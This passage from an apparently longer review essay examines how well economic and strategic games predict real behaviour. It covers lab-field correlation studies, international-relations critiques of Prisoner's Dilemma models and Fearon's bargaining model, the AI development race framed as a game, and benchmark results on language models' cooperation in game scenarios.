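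That number matters because it is the average from earlier research. The published version, Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, includes a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, give its main results: the mean lab-field correlation was 0.14, and 39.7 per cent of the correlations were significant. Even in the papers that reported significant correlations, the average was only 0.27, according to Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2020), in *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*

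A correlation of 0.14 accounts for about 2 per cent of the differences between people. Suppose somebody has to pick the more generous of two strangers, knowing only how each played. If both measures follow a bell curve, picking the one who gave more in the game is right about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The true average correlation may be even lower because, as Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez note, researchers are more likely to submit and publish positive results.

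### What a laboratory result has to predict

Camerer (2011), in *The Promise and Success of Lab-Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics*, replied to Levitt and List that most experiments test general principles, such as how people respond to punishment, and don't try to forecast conduct in a particular place. Only someone with a policy in mind, Camerer argued, needs the result to hold in one market or town. Camerer also argued that scrutiny, stakes and the choice of subjects are not inherent defects of laboratories, because experimenters can vary them. Camerer found that lab and field results mostly agreed where researchers had deliberately matched an experiment to a field setting.

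The first part of this defence is sound, but it doesn't help a tester decide whether to release a particular system, which is a policy use in Camerer's sense. The last part helps only if the test closely resembles the deployment, and matrix games are designed not to resemble any particular setting.

Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, argue more narrowly that it matters whether the direction of an effect carries over outside the laboratory, and that few experimenters expect its size to. If punishment raises contributions in the laboratory, it should also raise them elsewhere, though by a different amount. Levitt and List concede part of this when they say that experiments aimed at qualitative insights can give a crucial first understanding of a mechanism.

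The direction of an effect is easier to predict than its size, but some of the laboratory results above failed to predict even the direction. Higher offers brought better cards in the laboratory but made little difference at the card show, unless reputation was involved. The gift raised workers' effort in the morning, as laboratory results predicted, but the effect was gone by the next day.

Kessler and Vesterlund's argument also concerns averages across a group, while a tester may want to know about individuals. Cobben and colleagues' GT-HarmBench contains both kinds of result. The finding that a mediator's advice helps models reach the best joint outcome concerns the direction of an effect, which might well hold in deployment even if the size of the gain differs. The ranking of the models concerns individuals. If models were like the people in London, the ranking would be little help in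 deciding which of them to trust, even if the mediator's effect were reliable.

### Averaging over many choices

A low correlation might mean only that both measurements are noisy. A single move in a Prisoner's Dilemma is one yes-or-no answer, which is as limited a measure of a person as one multiple-choice question is of a student. Whether a person gives blood on a particular day is also a poor measure of how helpful they are in general.

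Haesevoets and colleagues tested this with 178 Belgian psychology students. Each played eight versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma with different payoffs, eight of a public goods game, and eight of a commons dilemma, in which four players decide how much to take from a shared pool. The students also answered questions about 12 kinds of helpful behaviour, including blood donation, volunteering and recycling. The table gives average correlations.

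| Game | One version, one behaviour | Eight versions, one behaviour | One version, all behaviours combined | Eight versions, all behaviours combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Public goods | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Commons dilemma | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Standard measurement theory predicts these gains well. If any two versions of a game correlate with each other at ρ, averaging k versions multiplies the game's correlation with anything else by

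**√(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)).**

The eight Prisoner's Dilemmas had a combined reliability of 0.80, which implies that ρ was about one third. With k = 8, the formula gives a factor of 1.55, which raises 0.11 to 0.17 and 0.18 to 0.28, matching the table. Averaging helped less in the public goods game because people contributed similar amounts each time, so a single version was already a fairly precise measure.

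The formula also shows the limit of averaging. As k grows, the multiplier approaches √(1/ρ), or about 1.73, so even an unlimited number of Prisoner's Dilemmas would raise the last correlation only from 0.28 to about 0.31. In tests of language models, which can easily play thousands of games, adding games will soon remove the noise from the score but leave most of the gap between the game and the behaviour.

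All the helpful behaviour in this study is self-reported, and some of it is hypothetical. A student who wants to look good could do so in both the questionnaire and the games, which would inflate the correlations.

Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, collected better data on daily life. They had participants reconstruct each of 14 days in detail and recorded every helpful act. The same participants played three games on seven occasions. Behavior in the games again correlated weakly with single acts. The correlation rose substantially as the researchers combined more acts and more rounds, and rose further when they corrected statistically for measurement error. They conclude that the games capture a real underlying disposition.

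Other results support the idea of a disposition, at least inside the laboratory. Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel (2022), in *Improving the measurement of prosociality through aggregation of game behavior*, report an average correlation of 0.31 between choices in five different social dilemmas and 0.36 between choices in 16 versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The games have decent convergent validity but much weaker predictive validity, which is highest for a person's average conduct over many occasions.

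An average is the right target in some cases, such as when a company cares mainly about how its purchasing agent behaves across ten thousand small negotiations. But for one decision, such as whether an agent breaks off talks in a crisis, the relevant figures for the Prisoner's Dilemma are those for a single behaviour, 0.11 and 0.17.

### Making the game more like the field

In *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez chose one particular act to predict, then changed the dictator game step by step until it resembled that act. Students in Barcelona played one or two versions of the game, each for about €5. A few days later they returned for unrelated tasks, collected €15 in cash and walked out through a university square, where an assistant with a bucket asked them to give to a charity. Some weeks later, they received an email about volunteering,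 and the researchers recorded which links they clicked.

Each version of the game kept the changes from the versions above it. About 100 people completed each version and the walk through the square.

| Version of the dictator game | Average gift | Correlation with giving in the square | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with another student as recipient | €1.38 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
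| A charity is the recipient | €2.24 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Players first earn the money | €1.34 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| An assistant with a bucket asks in person | €1.21 | 0.65 | 0.03 |

Almost all of the improvement came when people had to earn the money by typing character sequences into a computer. The last step, from 0.58 to 0.65, could easily be chance (p = 0.45). The researchers added the features in a fixed order, so earned money may matter this much only when the recipient is already a charity.

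In the second row, naming a charity made the game look more like the situation in the square and raised the average gift by more than 60 per cent. But it did not improve prediction, because many people gave the charity money they had just been handed and then walked past the bucket. Those who gave nothing in the square had given €1.96 on average in this version of the game. A tester who adds realistic details to a matrix game can't tell by looking at them which ones will improve prediction.

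At 0.65, an attempt to pick the more generous of two players would succeed about 73 per cent of the time. But the last version is arguably hardly a game. The students left a room, met an assistant with a charity bucket and decided whether to give, then did nearly the same thing a few days later. The result mostly shows that people treat charity collectors consistently. The third version is more impressive because it reached 0.58 with people typing a number into a computer.

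The two versions that best predicted giving in the square did not predict interest in volunteering at all (last column). The two field behaviours were almost uncorrelated with each other (0.02 across 366 people), so no single score could have predicted both well. Personality questionnaires did no better, and none of their correlations with giving in the square was larger than 0.13.

Averaging results over many plain games can measure a general tendency, while a game built around one setting can predict conduct in that setting. Wang and Navarro-Martinez recommend the second approach for experiments on a particular kind of behaviour, but still see a place for plain games in experiments on a general trait or an abstract theory.

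### Deciding in advance what a game should predict

All of these correlations depend on which behaviour the researcher compares with the game. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez deliberately avoided pairing particular games with particular requests. A defender of the public goods game can therefore say that it was never meant to measure willingness to carry boxes. The one significant result is just as easy to defend, since giving to a distant charity means trusting strangers to use the money well, which resembles the trust game.

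Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, argue that the whole field has been held back because researchers can easily explain a game's result whether or not it predicts behaviour. They can say the game was not meant for the behaviour it failed to predict, or find an analogy afterwards if it succeeded. Studies have compared these games with behaviour as varied as shrimp fishing, beer drinking and voting in school elections.

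Navarro-Martinez and Pirla reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals to find out what researchers expect the games to predict. The papers used the dictator, ultimatum, trust or public goods game in a plain form and had no field data. Of these papers, 65 per cent mentioned real settings to which the results should apply. Together they named 46 different settings, from sibling rivalry and tipping to taxation and military action, and a claim that one game sheds light on all of them is very hard to refute.

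They then used a language model to extend the review to 433 papers in six other journals, and it found such claims in 88 per cent of them. This figure is probably too high by the standard of the first review, because the model also found claims in 87 per cent of papers from the original journals. The model found similar kinds of setting, though, and a survey of 89 experimental economists gave broadly similar results. Charity, social and household life, and the dynamics of groups and teams ranked near the top, and saving for retirement, which the researchers had added as a check, ranked near the bottom.

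Specialists agree to some extent about what these games are for, and Navarro-Martinez and Pirla offer the resulting list as a guide for choosing field settings before a study begins. They did not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the same precaution would work for it. Before running the game on a pricing model, a tester can write down which behavior the score should predict, such as how often the model undercuts a rival in its first month of use, and how weak a correlation would count as failure.

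## What international relations scholars objected to

Scholars of international relations have argued mostly about the representation claim, that is, whether the games they write down describe the conflicts they study. This is because they cannot run laboratory experiments on states such as the Soviet Union, whereas economists can watch a person play a game and then see whether the same person gives money to a charity collector.

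### Sorting world politics by game

In the early 1980s, several American political scientists tried to explain why states sometimes cooperate even though no world government can enforce their promises. Their work became known as cooperation theory. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, the opening essay of a 1985 collection, Oye names three things that should affect whether states cooperate: the payoffs, the shadow of the future (how much states weigh their later dealings with each other) and the number of states involved.

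Oye sets two conditions on the payoffs for a problem to be interesting. Both sides must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection (R > P), or there is nothing to gain. Each must also prefer defecting alone to cooperating alone (T > S), or nobody has a reason to cheat. The Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt meet both conditions. Deadlock fails the first, and what Oye calls Harmony fails the second. For example, a committed free-trader would open the borders whatever other countries did, though Oye says such people are more common on economics faculties than in trade ministries.

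Contributors to the collection applied this framework to arms races, the outbreak of the First World War, trade wars and the currency conflicts of the 1930s. Others used it to explain why international agreements differ so much. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) describes how Arthur Stein and Duncan Snidal separated Prisoner's Dilemmas from coordination problems. Stein put the US-Soviet arms limitation talks and the International Coffee Agreement in the first group, and agreements on product standards and air traffic in the second. The distinction is useful in practice because an arms treaty needs inspectors far more than an air traffic agreement does.

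The framework also helped identify remedies. A state that buys defensive instead of offensive weapons has less to gain from a surprise attack, which lowers its T. Its rival also has less reason to fear an attack. If T falls below R for both sides, a Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt.

### Metaphor, analogy, model and theory

People can mean very different things when they call a conflict a Prisoner's Dilemma. In *The Game Theory of International Politics*, Snidal (1985) distinguishes four uses of games.

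A metaphor has only loose rules for matching its parts to the world. Someone who calls a nuclear crisis a game of Chicken conveys the danger without committing to particular payoffs. Adding mathematics doesn't turn a metaphor into a better kind of comparison. Snidal's example is a 1967 paper that compared arms rivalry to the motion of springs, using sophisticated equations that produced no useful results. An analogy matches the world more closely than a metaphor does, as when scholars compare states to the few large firms in a concentrated market.

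A model's conclusions must follow from its stated assumptions, though they may surprise the person who made those assumptions. A theory supplies the rules that connect the model to the world, so the same model can belong to several theories, just as physicists use waves to describe both water and light. The political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas fits both a theory in which states calculate their interests and one in which successful habits spread without calculation.

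By this standard, the arms-race story in GT-HarmBench is a model with very little theory behind it. Its payoffs are exact, but no rule connects them to what a real defence minister wants. The screening model also matched each strategic risk to three different games on average.

### The wrong game, and the wrong kind of game

Cooperation theorists used the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt to argue that much conflict results from the lack of a world government, even when no government is aggressive. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, replied that these games are usually inadequate models of international cooperation.

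One reason is that the parties may have no shared interest. Oye passes on Wagner's warning that an analyst who sees a conflict should consider Deadlock before asking why two states failed to cooperate, and that one who sees cooperation should consider Harmony before asking how they overcame the temptation to cheat. No one can follow this advice with a benchmark that leaves out Deadlock, as GT-HarmBench does.

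Timing is another problem. Zagare and Slantchev, in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, cite Wagner's point that games with one simultaneous move are poor models of crises, because moves and countermoves decide how a crisis ends. Strategists often modelled the Cold War nuclear standoff as Chicken, but mutual restraint is not an equilibrium in Chicken without randomising, so the game doesn't explain why the superpowers never went to war with each other. Schelling's explanation was that both sides feared a small challenge could escalate beyond anyone's control, a process that the game's four-cell table leaves out.

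Zagare and Slantchev add that the same strategists drew two conflicting theories from Chicken. When advising on crises, they treated the threat of nuclear war as a way to win concessions, but in their work on deterrence they started from the absurdity of nuclear war and asked how to avoid confrontation altogether. Because the game's payoff table fits both theories, a government can't use it to choose between them.

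Snidal agreed with Wagner's criticism of analysts who represent a series of moves in a single two-by-two table, but found a similar mistake in Wagner's own longer game. Snidal preferred games that repeat the same choice, because they keep each decision clearly separate from the next.

### Where preferences come from

Anyone writing down a game must first decide what each side wants. Jervis (1988), in *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation*, objects that cooperation theorists took preferences as given, without examining how often states are in a Prisoner's Dilemma or how preferences form and change. This leaves out an important way for conflicts to end, since a new government may want different things from the old one.

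Jervis also considers "cooperation" and "defection" problematic concepts, and Oye gives examples of why. The United States disagreed with the Soviet Union about what violated the terms of détente, their attempt to relax tensions in the 1970s, and with the European Community about whether support for a domestic industry was a hidden export subsidy. In a dispute like this, each side can sincerely believe that it cooperated and the other defected. If each then punishes the other's supposed defection, the usual strategy for sustaining cooperation makes things worse.

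Joanne Gowa raised a related doubt in *Anarchy, egoism, and third images* (1986), a review of Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation*. Northcott and Alexandrova write in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* that Gowa was generally sympathetic to formal models but not convinced that Axelrod had found the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma in his main historical case. Fearon points out more generally that cooperation theory gave no guidance on assigning preferences. Scholars therefore had to settle most of a case by argument before the game could add anything.

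Part of this problem is easier with AI agents because a tester can read their instructions, which historians can't do with most governments. But the operator can change those instructions overnight. If the operator tells a pricing agent to protect its margin one day and to gain market share the next, the game it plays against the same rival changes too.

### Bargaining comes before enforcement

Fearon argues that even if scholars agreed on what every state wants, it would be a mistake to ask which two-by-two game fits. There are almost always many ways to write a treaty, and the parties prefer different ones. They have to bargain over the terms and then make sure that everyone keeps to them, so they face a coordination problem followed by something like a Prisoner's Dilemma.

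Fearon defines a bargaining problem as one in which the parties prefer any of several workable agreements to none but disagree about which is best. Chicken and Battle of the Sexes reduce this problem to its simplest form. But real bargaining takes time, and the parties usually don't know the least that the other side would accept. In a game with one simultaneous move, players can't make an offer, reject one or wait for a better one. A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma also leaves out bargaining, because "cooperate" there means keeping an agreement whose terms are already settled.

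Fearon's own model has two phases. Suppose a treaty would produce benefits worth 1 a year, and only two versions of it are possible. One gives 0.75 to state 1 and 0.25 to state 2, and the other reverses the shares.

1. In the bargaining phase, each state holds out for the version it prefers. Both lose c a year while they wait, and the phase ends when one of them gives in. Economists call this a war of attrition.
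2. In the enforcement phase, the states play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under the version they chose. A state that cheats gets a per year until the other notices, which takes a time Δ. After that, both defect forever and lose c a year.

Both states discount future benefits at a rate r per year, so a low r means a long shadow of the future.

It is easiest to start with enforcement. A state with a share of z gets z a year if it keeps the treaty. Comparing this with what it gets by cheating shows that it will keep the treaty if

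**rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)].**

Patience and quick detection therefore both help, as cooperation theorists had said. The condition is harder to meet for the state with the smaller share, so an even split is the easiest to enforce if both states lose equally from having no treaty.

Now consider state 2 in the bargaining phase. Each year of holding out costs it c plus the 0.25 it could have had by giving in. If state 1 gives in first, state 2 gains an extra 0.5 a year forever, which is worth 0.5/r today. The more patient state 2 is, the larger this prize becomes, while a year's delay costs the same. In equilibrium, each state must be just willing to give in, so its rival has to become less likely to do so. If the standoff doesn't end at once, it lasts on average

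**d / (r(1 + 2c − d)) years,**

where d is the difference between a state's shares under the two versions, 0.5 here. The table applies both formulas with a = 2 and c = 0.5.

| Discount rate | Slowest detection that still keeps the smaller party honest | Average standoff |
|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 9 months | 8 months |
| 10% a year | 3.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 5% a year | 7.1 years | 6.7 years |

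More patient states can enforce a treaty that is harder to monitor, but they take longer to agree on one. The game also has equilibria in which one state gives in immediately. Fearon therefore predicts that damaging standoffs will sometimes occur where cooperation theory leads one to expect cooperation, and that they are more likely when states care more about the future.

In another version of the model, each state knows its own cost of delay but not its rival's. A state with a low cost holds out longer, which credibly signals that it can manage without an agreement. In Fearon's example, costs lie between 1 and 2, the winner gets the whole benefit, and a state with cost c gives in after ln[c/(2(c − 1))]/r years. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a state with a cost of 2 gives in immediately and one with a cost of 1.5 gives in after four years. Fearon puts the average delay at roughly 1/r,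 or ten years, but that is the average time at which the more stubborn state would have given in. The standoff ends when the less stubborn state gives in, after about three years on average. The delay still grows as r falls, so the main result holds.

### The evidence for Fearon's model

Fearon's main case is the nuclear arms race of the 1950s. Both superpowers expected to deal with each other for a long time, and the race was expensive, so in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma we would expect them to have worked towards limits. One historian of the talks concluded that American officials were in Deadlock and preferred racing to any treaty they could get. Fearon thinks they were holding out for better terms. In 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet bloc could not "indefinitely sustain the effort" to match American military output, and that the United States should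 not give up this bargaining power for little in return.

Monitoring also mattered. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory, and Fearon accepts that this prevented some serious negotiation. Satellites solved much of the problem in the 1960s. The main obstacles in the arms talks that followed were disagreements over terms, namely which missiles to count and how many each side could keep.

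Trade talks show a similar pattern. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, negotiators made their key concessions just before the American government's authority to sign a deal ran out. In the talks of the following decades, too, negotiators spent far more effort on who would make concessions than on who might cheat. But Fearon warns against concluding that cheating is unimportant. Governments rarely bargain seriously over a deal they don't expect to be able to enforce, so anyone who studies only serious negotiations will miss the cases where fear of cheating prevented them.

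The evidence that patience itself causes delay is weaker. Fearon can't measure a government's discount rate, so he uses the expected life of an agreement instead. Border disputes, which lead to lasting settlements, often drag on for decades, while states quickly agree on short-lived actions such as joint intervention in currency markets. But these cases differ in many other ways, including how much voters care about them.

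The model also assumes that only two treaties are possible. If the parties can propose any compromise, some theories predict quick agreement and others predict long standoffs. Fearon says states make few offers partly because each new one requires agreement among ministries and interest groups at home. AI agents can draft a hundred compromises in a minute, which might shorten their standoffs unless managers have to approve each one.

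A tester who uses only a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma will miss the phase in which the parties bargain over terms. Two models that keep all their agreements might still spend months failing to reach one. In the talks over Meta's shopping assistant, "cooperate" has no meaning until Amazon and Meta settle what each will get.

### The trench truces

The philosophers of science Northcott and Alexandrova ask whether the Prisoner's Dilemma has explained any real cooperation. They find almost 16,000 articles about it since 1960 in one journal database, but very few that apply it in detail to events outside the laboratory. They therefore examine the most famous application, Axelrod's account of informal truces on the Western Front in the First World War.

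British and German soldiers often avoided killing each other, despite constant pressure from their commanders. Axelrod argued that they were in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and played Tit-for-Tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move. Much of the evidence fits. Soldiers answered a breach with limited retaliation, and they showed how accurately they could shoot by hitting harmless targets such as barns. Experienced men taught the local rules to newly arrived units, so a truce could outlast the soldiers who began it.

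Axelrod's most striking evidence concerns how the truces ended. Commanders began ordering raids on enemy trenches, which had to produce either prisoners or casualties. Soldiers could pretend to fight by firing over the enemy's heads, but they could not fake a raid. The raids provoked retaliation, and the truces collapsed.

Northcott and Alexandrova compare this account with its source, a history of trench warfare by John Ashworth based on letters, archives and interviews. Soldiers typically retaliated three times as strongly as Tit-for-Tat prescribes. Breaches of the truces were common, although two players who follow Tit-for-Tat without error never defect. The truces also took on moral and ritual significance, which helped them last. Axelrod acknowledged this and suggested that it might amount to a change in the payoffs, in which case the soldiers may have ended up playing a different game.

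The larger gap is that, by Ashworth's estimate, truces existed only about a quarter of the time. He explained this partly by the type of unit, since truces arose overwhelmingly between non-elite units. A table with one British player and one German player can't represent differences between units or the division between infantry and artillery. Infantrymen who wanted the enemy's guns to stop would have their own gunners shell the enemy's infantry, who then pressed the gunners behind them to stop.

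Some of this criticism is too demanding. A model of reciprocity doesn't need to explain every feature of a war, and retaliation at three to one is still a form of reciprocity. The raids are also fairly good evidence for Axelrod, because they took away the soldiers' ability to hold back and the truces then broke down. But Ashworth had already explained this without the game, and the soldiers had expected it. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma also has many equilibria, so it is compatible with a truce on one stretch of the front and none on the next, but doesn't explain the difference.

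A tester would face the same problem with petrol stations. Even if the tester knows that two stations are in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they don't know whether the stations will keep prices high. Researchers had to learn that from price records.

### What defenders of simple games can say

Oye defends a common framework because it lets scholars compare cases that specialists had kept apart. Writing down the payoffs can show similarities between a trade war and an arms race, and suggest that a remedy from one field might work in the other. Snidal adds that a model makes people state their assumptions and keep them consistent. He wants scholars to treat an important omission as a reason to improve the model.

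The critics use this defence themselves. Fearon found a flaw in cooperation theory by building a better game, which showed that patience can delay agreement. That effect would have been hard to see without a game. The objection that two-by-two games misrepresent bargaining is therefore not an objection to game theory in general. Northcott and Alexandrova report that bargaining models have since become the norm in international relations because scholars can build them to fit particular negotiations.

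A more elaborate game isn't necessarily better tested. In *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?*, Walt (1999) accepts that formal methods help scholars make precise and consistent arguments. But Walt found few new hypotheses and little careful testing in prominent work on international security, even though the mathematics had become much more complex.

Northcott and Alexandrova also doubt that simple games at least direct attention to the right questions. They accept that the Prisoner's Dilemma showed very clearly how individual and collective interests can diverge. But they argue that in the case of the trenches it drew attention away from what a peacemaker would most want to know, such as how truces began and how soldiers kept small breaches from spreading. Whether a game helps or distracts seems to depend on whether its user goes on to study the case.

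### Is the AI race a Prisoner's Dilemma?

The same dispute has returned in debates about advanced AI. Dan Hendrycks, in the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to explain why competing developers may neglect safety. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would be a trust dilemma, or Stag Hunt, because it would be so dangerous that both countries should prefer mutual restraint. Katja Grace, in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, describes another possibility, in which racing is bad for a developer whatever the others do.

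A small model shows what they disagree about. Two equally able developers can each be careful or hasty. A hasty developer always beats a careful one, and otherwise each wins half the time. If the winner was hasty, there is a probability p that its system causes a catastrophe, which leaves both with 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the loser gets v, which is somewhere between 0 and 1. The payoffs are then

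- T = 1 − p
- R = (1 + v)/2
- P = (1 − p)(1 + v)/2
- S = (1 − p)v

R is always greater than P, and P is always greater than S, so the type of game depends on whether T is greater than R. The race is a Prisoner's Dilemma when p < (1 − v)/2, because T is then greater than R, and a Stag Hunt when the risk is above that level. The dividing line is a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if losing is worth 0.2, and 10 per cent if losing is worth 0.8.

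So people who agree about everything else can choose different games because they disagree about how dangerous haste is or how bad it would be to lose. A government that thinks its rival's victory would be a disaster will see a Prisoner's Dilemma at levels of risk where a less worried government sees a Stag Hunt. Game theory cannot settle the disagreement, because p and v depend on the technology and on what the winner would do with it.

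The developers also need to agree about the risk. Suppose v is 0.2 and one developer puts the risk at 50 per cent and the other at 10 per cent. The second will be hasty whatever the first does. The first would like both to be careful, but it does better by being hasty against a hasty rival, since P is greater than S. Someone who calls the race a Stag Hunt because the risk is high therefore assumes that both developers believe it is high.

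Fearon's objection applies to both games. "Careful" might mean a limit on computing power, a pause in training or inspections of data centres, and each would favour some countries over others. A country that is ahead will probably want to freeze the current positions, while one that is behind will want to catch up first. If both expect an agreement to last for decades, they have a strong reason to hold out for good terms. But governments that consider every month of racing dangerous have more to lose from delay, which shortens the standoff in Fearon's model. A test in which a language model chooses between "limit" and "accelerate" leaves out the choice of terms, the expected length of the agreement and the harm from delay.

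### How the two critiques fit together

Political scientists mostly doubt that a payoff table describes the conflict at all, whereas economists can accept that the table is correct and mostly doubt that someone who cooperates in it will cooperate anywhere else.

The two groups agree that behaviour depends heavily on factors outside the four payoffs. Levitt and List emphasise scrutiny and moral norms, and Jervis emphasises beliefs, perceptions and values. Northcott and Alexandrova combine the two critiques when they reject laboratory experiments as a defence of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They argue that most of these experiments show which outside factors researchers have to add to the game before it predicts well, and they cite Levitt and List on the danger of assuming that laboratory results carry over to other settings. Members of both disciplines still accept that a simple game can illustrate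 a general mechanism, such as how private and joint gain come into conflict.

Their remedies differ from those of economists, who improved prediction by averaging over many choices or by making a game resemble one particular setting. If a tester did this for pricing software and found a game that reliably identified the programs that undercut their rivals, the game would help a company choose a program. But a government could not use it to predict what would happen if stations could raise their prices only once a day, because the correlation comes from markets under the old rule. That prediction requires a correct account of what the stations can do and what they gain from it.

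Political scientists represented conflict better by building games with offers, delays and hidden costs. Suppose a tester built such a game for Amazon and Meta, got every payoff right, and had two language models play it. The game might correctly show that both companies gain from an early deal, but the tester still wouldn't know whether a model that concedes after three simulated days would also concede when it has a real operator's instructions and real revenue is at stake.

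## Do games predict how language models behave in realistic tasks?

People's choices in economic games only weakly predict how they behave outside the laboratory. A tester can start with an easier check for a language model by presenting the same game in two ways. If the model's choice changes when only the presentation does, it may well change again in deployment.

### The same payoffs with and without a story

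Cobben and colleagues ran GT-HarmBench in three versions. The main version uses stories without numbers. The second adds the payoffs to the story. The third shows only the payoff table, with "Action A" and "Action B" as the options.

On average across 14 models, both players defected in 91 per cent of the 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas when given only the payoff table, and in 29 per cent when given only the stories. Here are the results for seven of the models.

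| Model | Both cooperate, story only | Both cooperate, payoffs only | Both defect, payoffs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 29% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 0% | 93% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 0% | 100% |

Without the story, the rate of mutual cooperation rounded to 0% for 12 of the 14 models. Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4.1 Fast, which were at opposite ends of the range in the stories, behaved identically. A score that barely differs between models can't predict which of them will cooperate elsewhere, even in a story with the same payoffs. GPT-4o, the main exception, was also the exception in *CoopEval*'s one-shot games, so results for bare payoffs at least seem consistent from one study to the next.

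Removing the story didn't always make models less cooperative. In Chicken, the success rate rose by 2 points on average, and Grok's rose from 54 to 92 per cent. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation rose from 70 to 90 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus but fell from 84 to 22 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. Most models seem to choose actions based on their own payoff, which always favours defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma but can favour restraint in the other two games.

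Llama 3.2 3B's perfect score on Prisoner's Dilemmas presented without a story is probably an accident. It defected in every one, as game theory recommends, but it also picked the worse option in every No Conflict game and matched its copy in every Coordination game. A model that always picked "Action B" would produce all three results.

Adding numbers to the stories had a smaller effect. In the two games that Cobben and colleagues compared, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the share of best joint outcomes fell by 10.6 percentage points on average and the share of equilibria rose by 7.7. Most of the drop in best joint outcomes came from the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, whose shares fell by 15 to 30 points. The share hardly changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and it rose for Grok.

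### Which version measures a disposition

A model can have a good reason to choose differently in a story than in a payoff table. The stories mention patients, workers and civilians, whom the table leaves out, and a model may cooperate for their sake. Claude 4.5 Opus could therefore have a stable disposition to avoid harming people that doesn't affect its choices in the table. The written reasoning of four models fits this explanation. Arguments about total welfare were 21 percentage points more common in decisions that led to the best joint outcome, and arguments about maximising one's own payoff were 27 points less common.

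Adding numbers to the stories is a better test of stability, because it introduces no new people and keeps the outcomes in the same order. But the numbers also show how large each payoff is, so a model that weighs its own gain against other people's losses could reasonably change some answers. Even so, a drop of 15 to 30 points suggests that seeing numbers pushes some models towards textbook play.

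The version with payoffs alone therefore mostly measures whether a model can find or remember the equilibrium. The stories come closer to measuring a disposition, at least for models that ignore the added numbers, but only a disposition to recommend restraint when a story describes the harm in words. A pricing agent that receives a spreadsheet of margins may behave more like the models that saw only payoffs. If so, Claude 4.5 Opus's 98 per cent would poorly predict its behaviour in that role.

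### From economic games to data analysis

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested more directly whether games predict behaviour in realistic tasks. In the study, 41 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters played six economic games. Teams of agents, each formed from a single model, then analysed data.

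Each game had ten players in two groups of five, who chose numbers from 0 to 10 over several rounds. In the second part, four teams worked in sequence. The first prepared a dataset, the second built a statistical model, the third evaluated it and the fourth wrote a report. Each team had two or three agents, and all the teams shared one budget of between $0.50 and $10. The researchers generated the datasets, so they knew the correct findings. Another language model scored each report for accuracy, quality and completeness, and the analysis puts these scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

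The statistical analysis has two levels. At the first, a model's average choice in a game is a noisy measurement of its true disposition θ:

**observed average = θ + sampling error**

At the second, the dispositions in all six games predict how well the model's teams did:

**score = α + β·θ + γ·x + δ·b + error**

Here x describes the working conditions, such as the task, the budget and the size of the teams. The controls in b are the model's size, whether it reasons before answering, and its scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge and mathematics. Each β is the change in the score when a model's behaviour in one game is one standard deviation higher, with everything else in the equation held constant. The researchers estimated both levels together, using 17,388 team runs in 3,473 combinations of model and conditions.

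| Game and measure | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest Link: effort, where the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Collective Risk: contributions towards avoiding a shared loss | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| O-Ring: units withdrawn from a pool to improve one's own work | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Common pool: tokens taken | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
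| Common pool with penalties: tokens taken | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Public goods: tokens given to one's group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

Every game predicted at least one outcome. The 95 per cent interval excludes zero for 17 of the 18 effects, all except the common pool's effect on completeness. But the Collective Risk effects are tiny, and only O-Ring's effects are in the same direction for all three outcomes.

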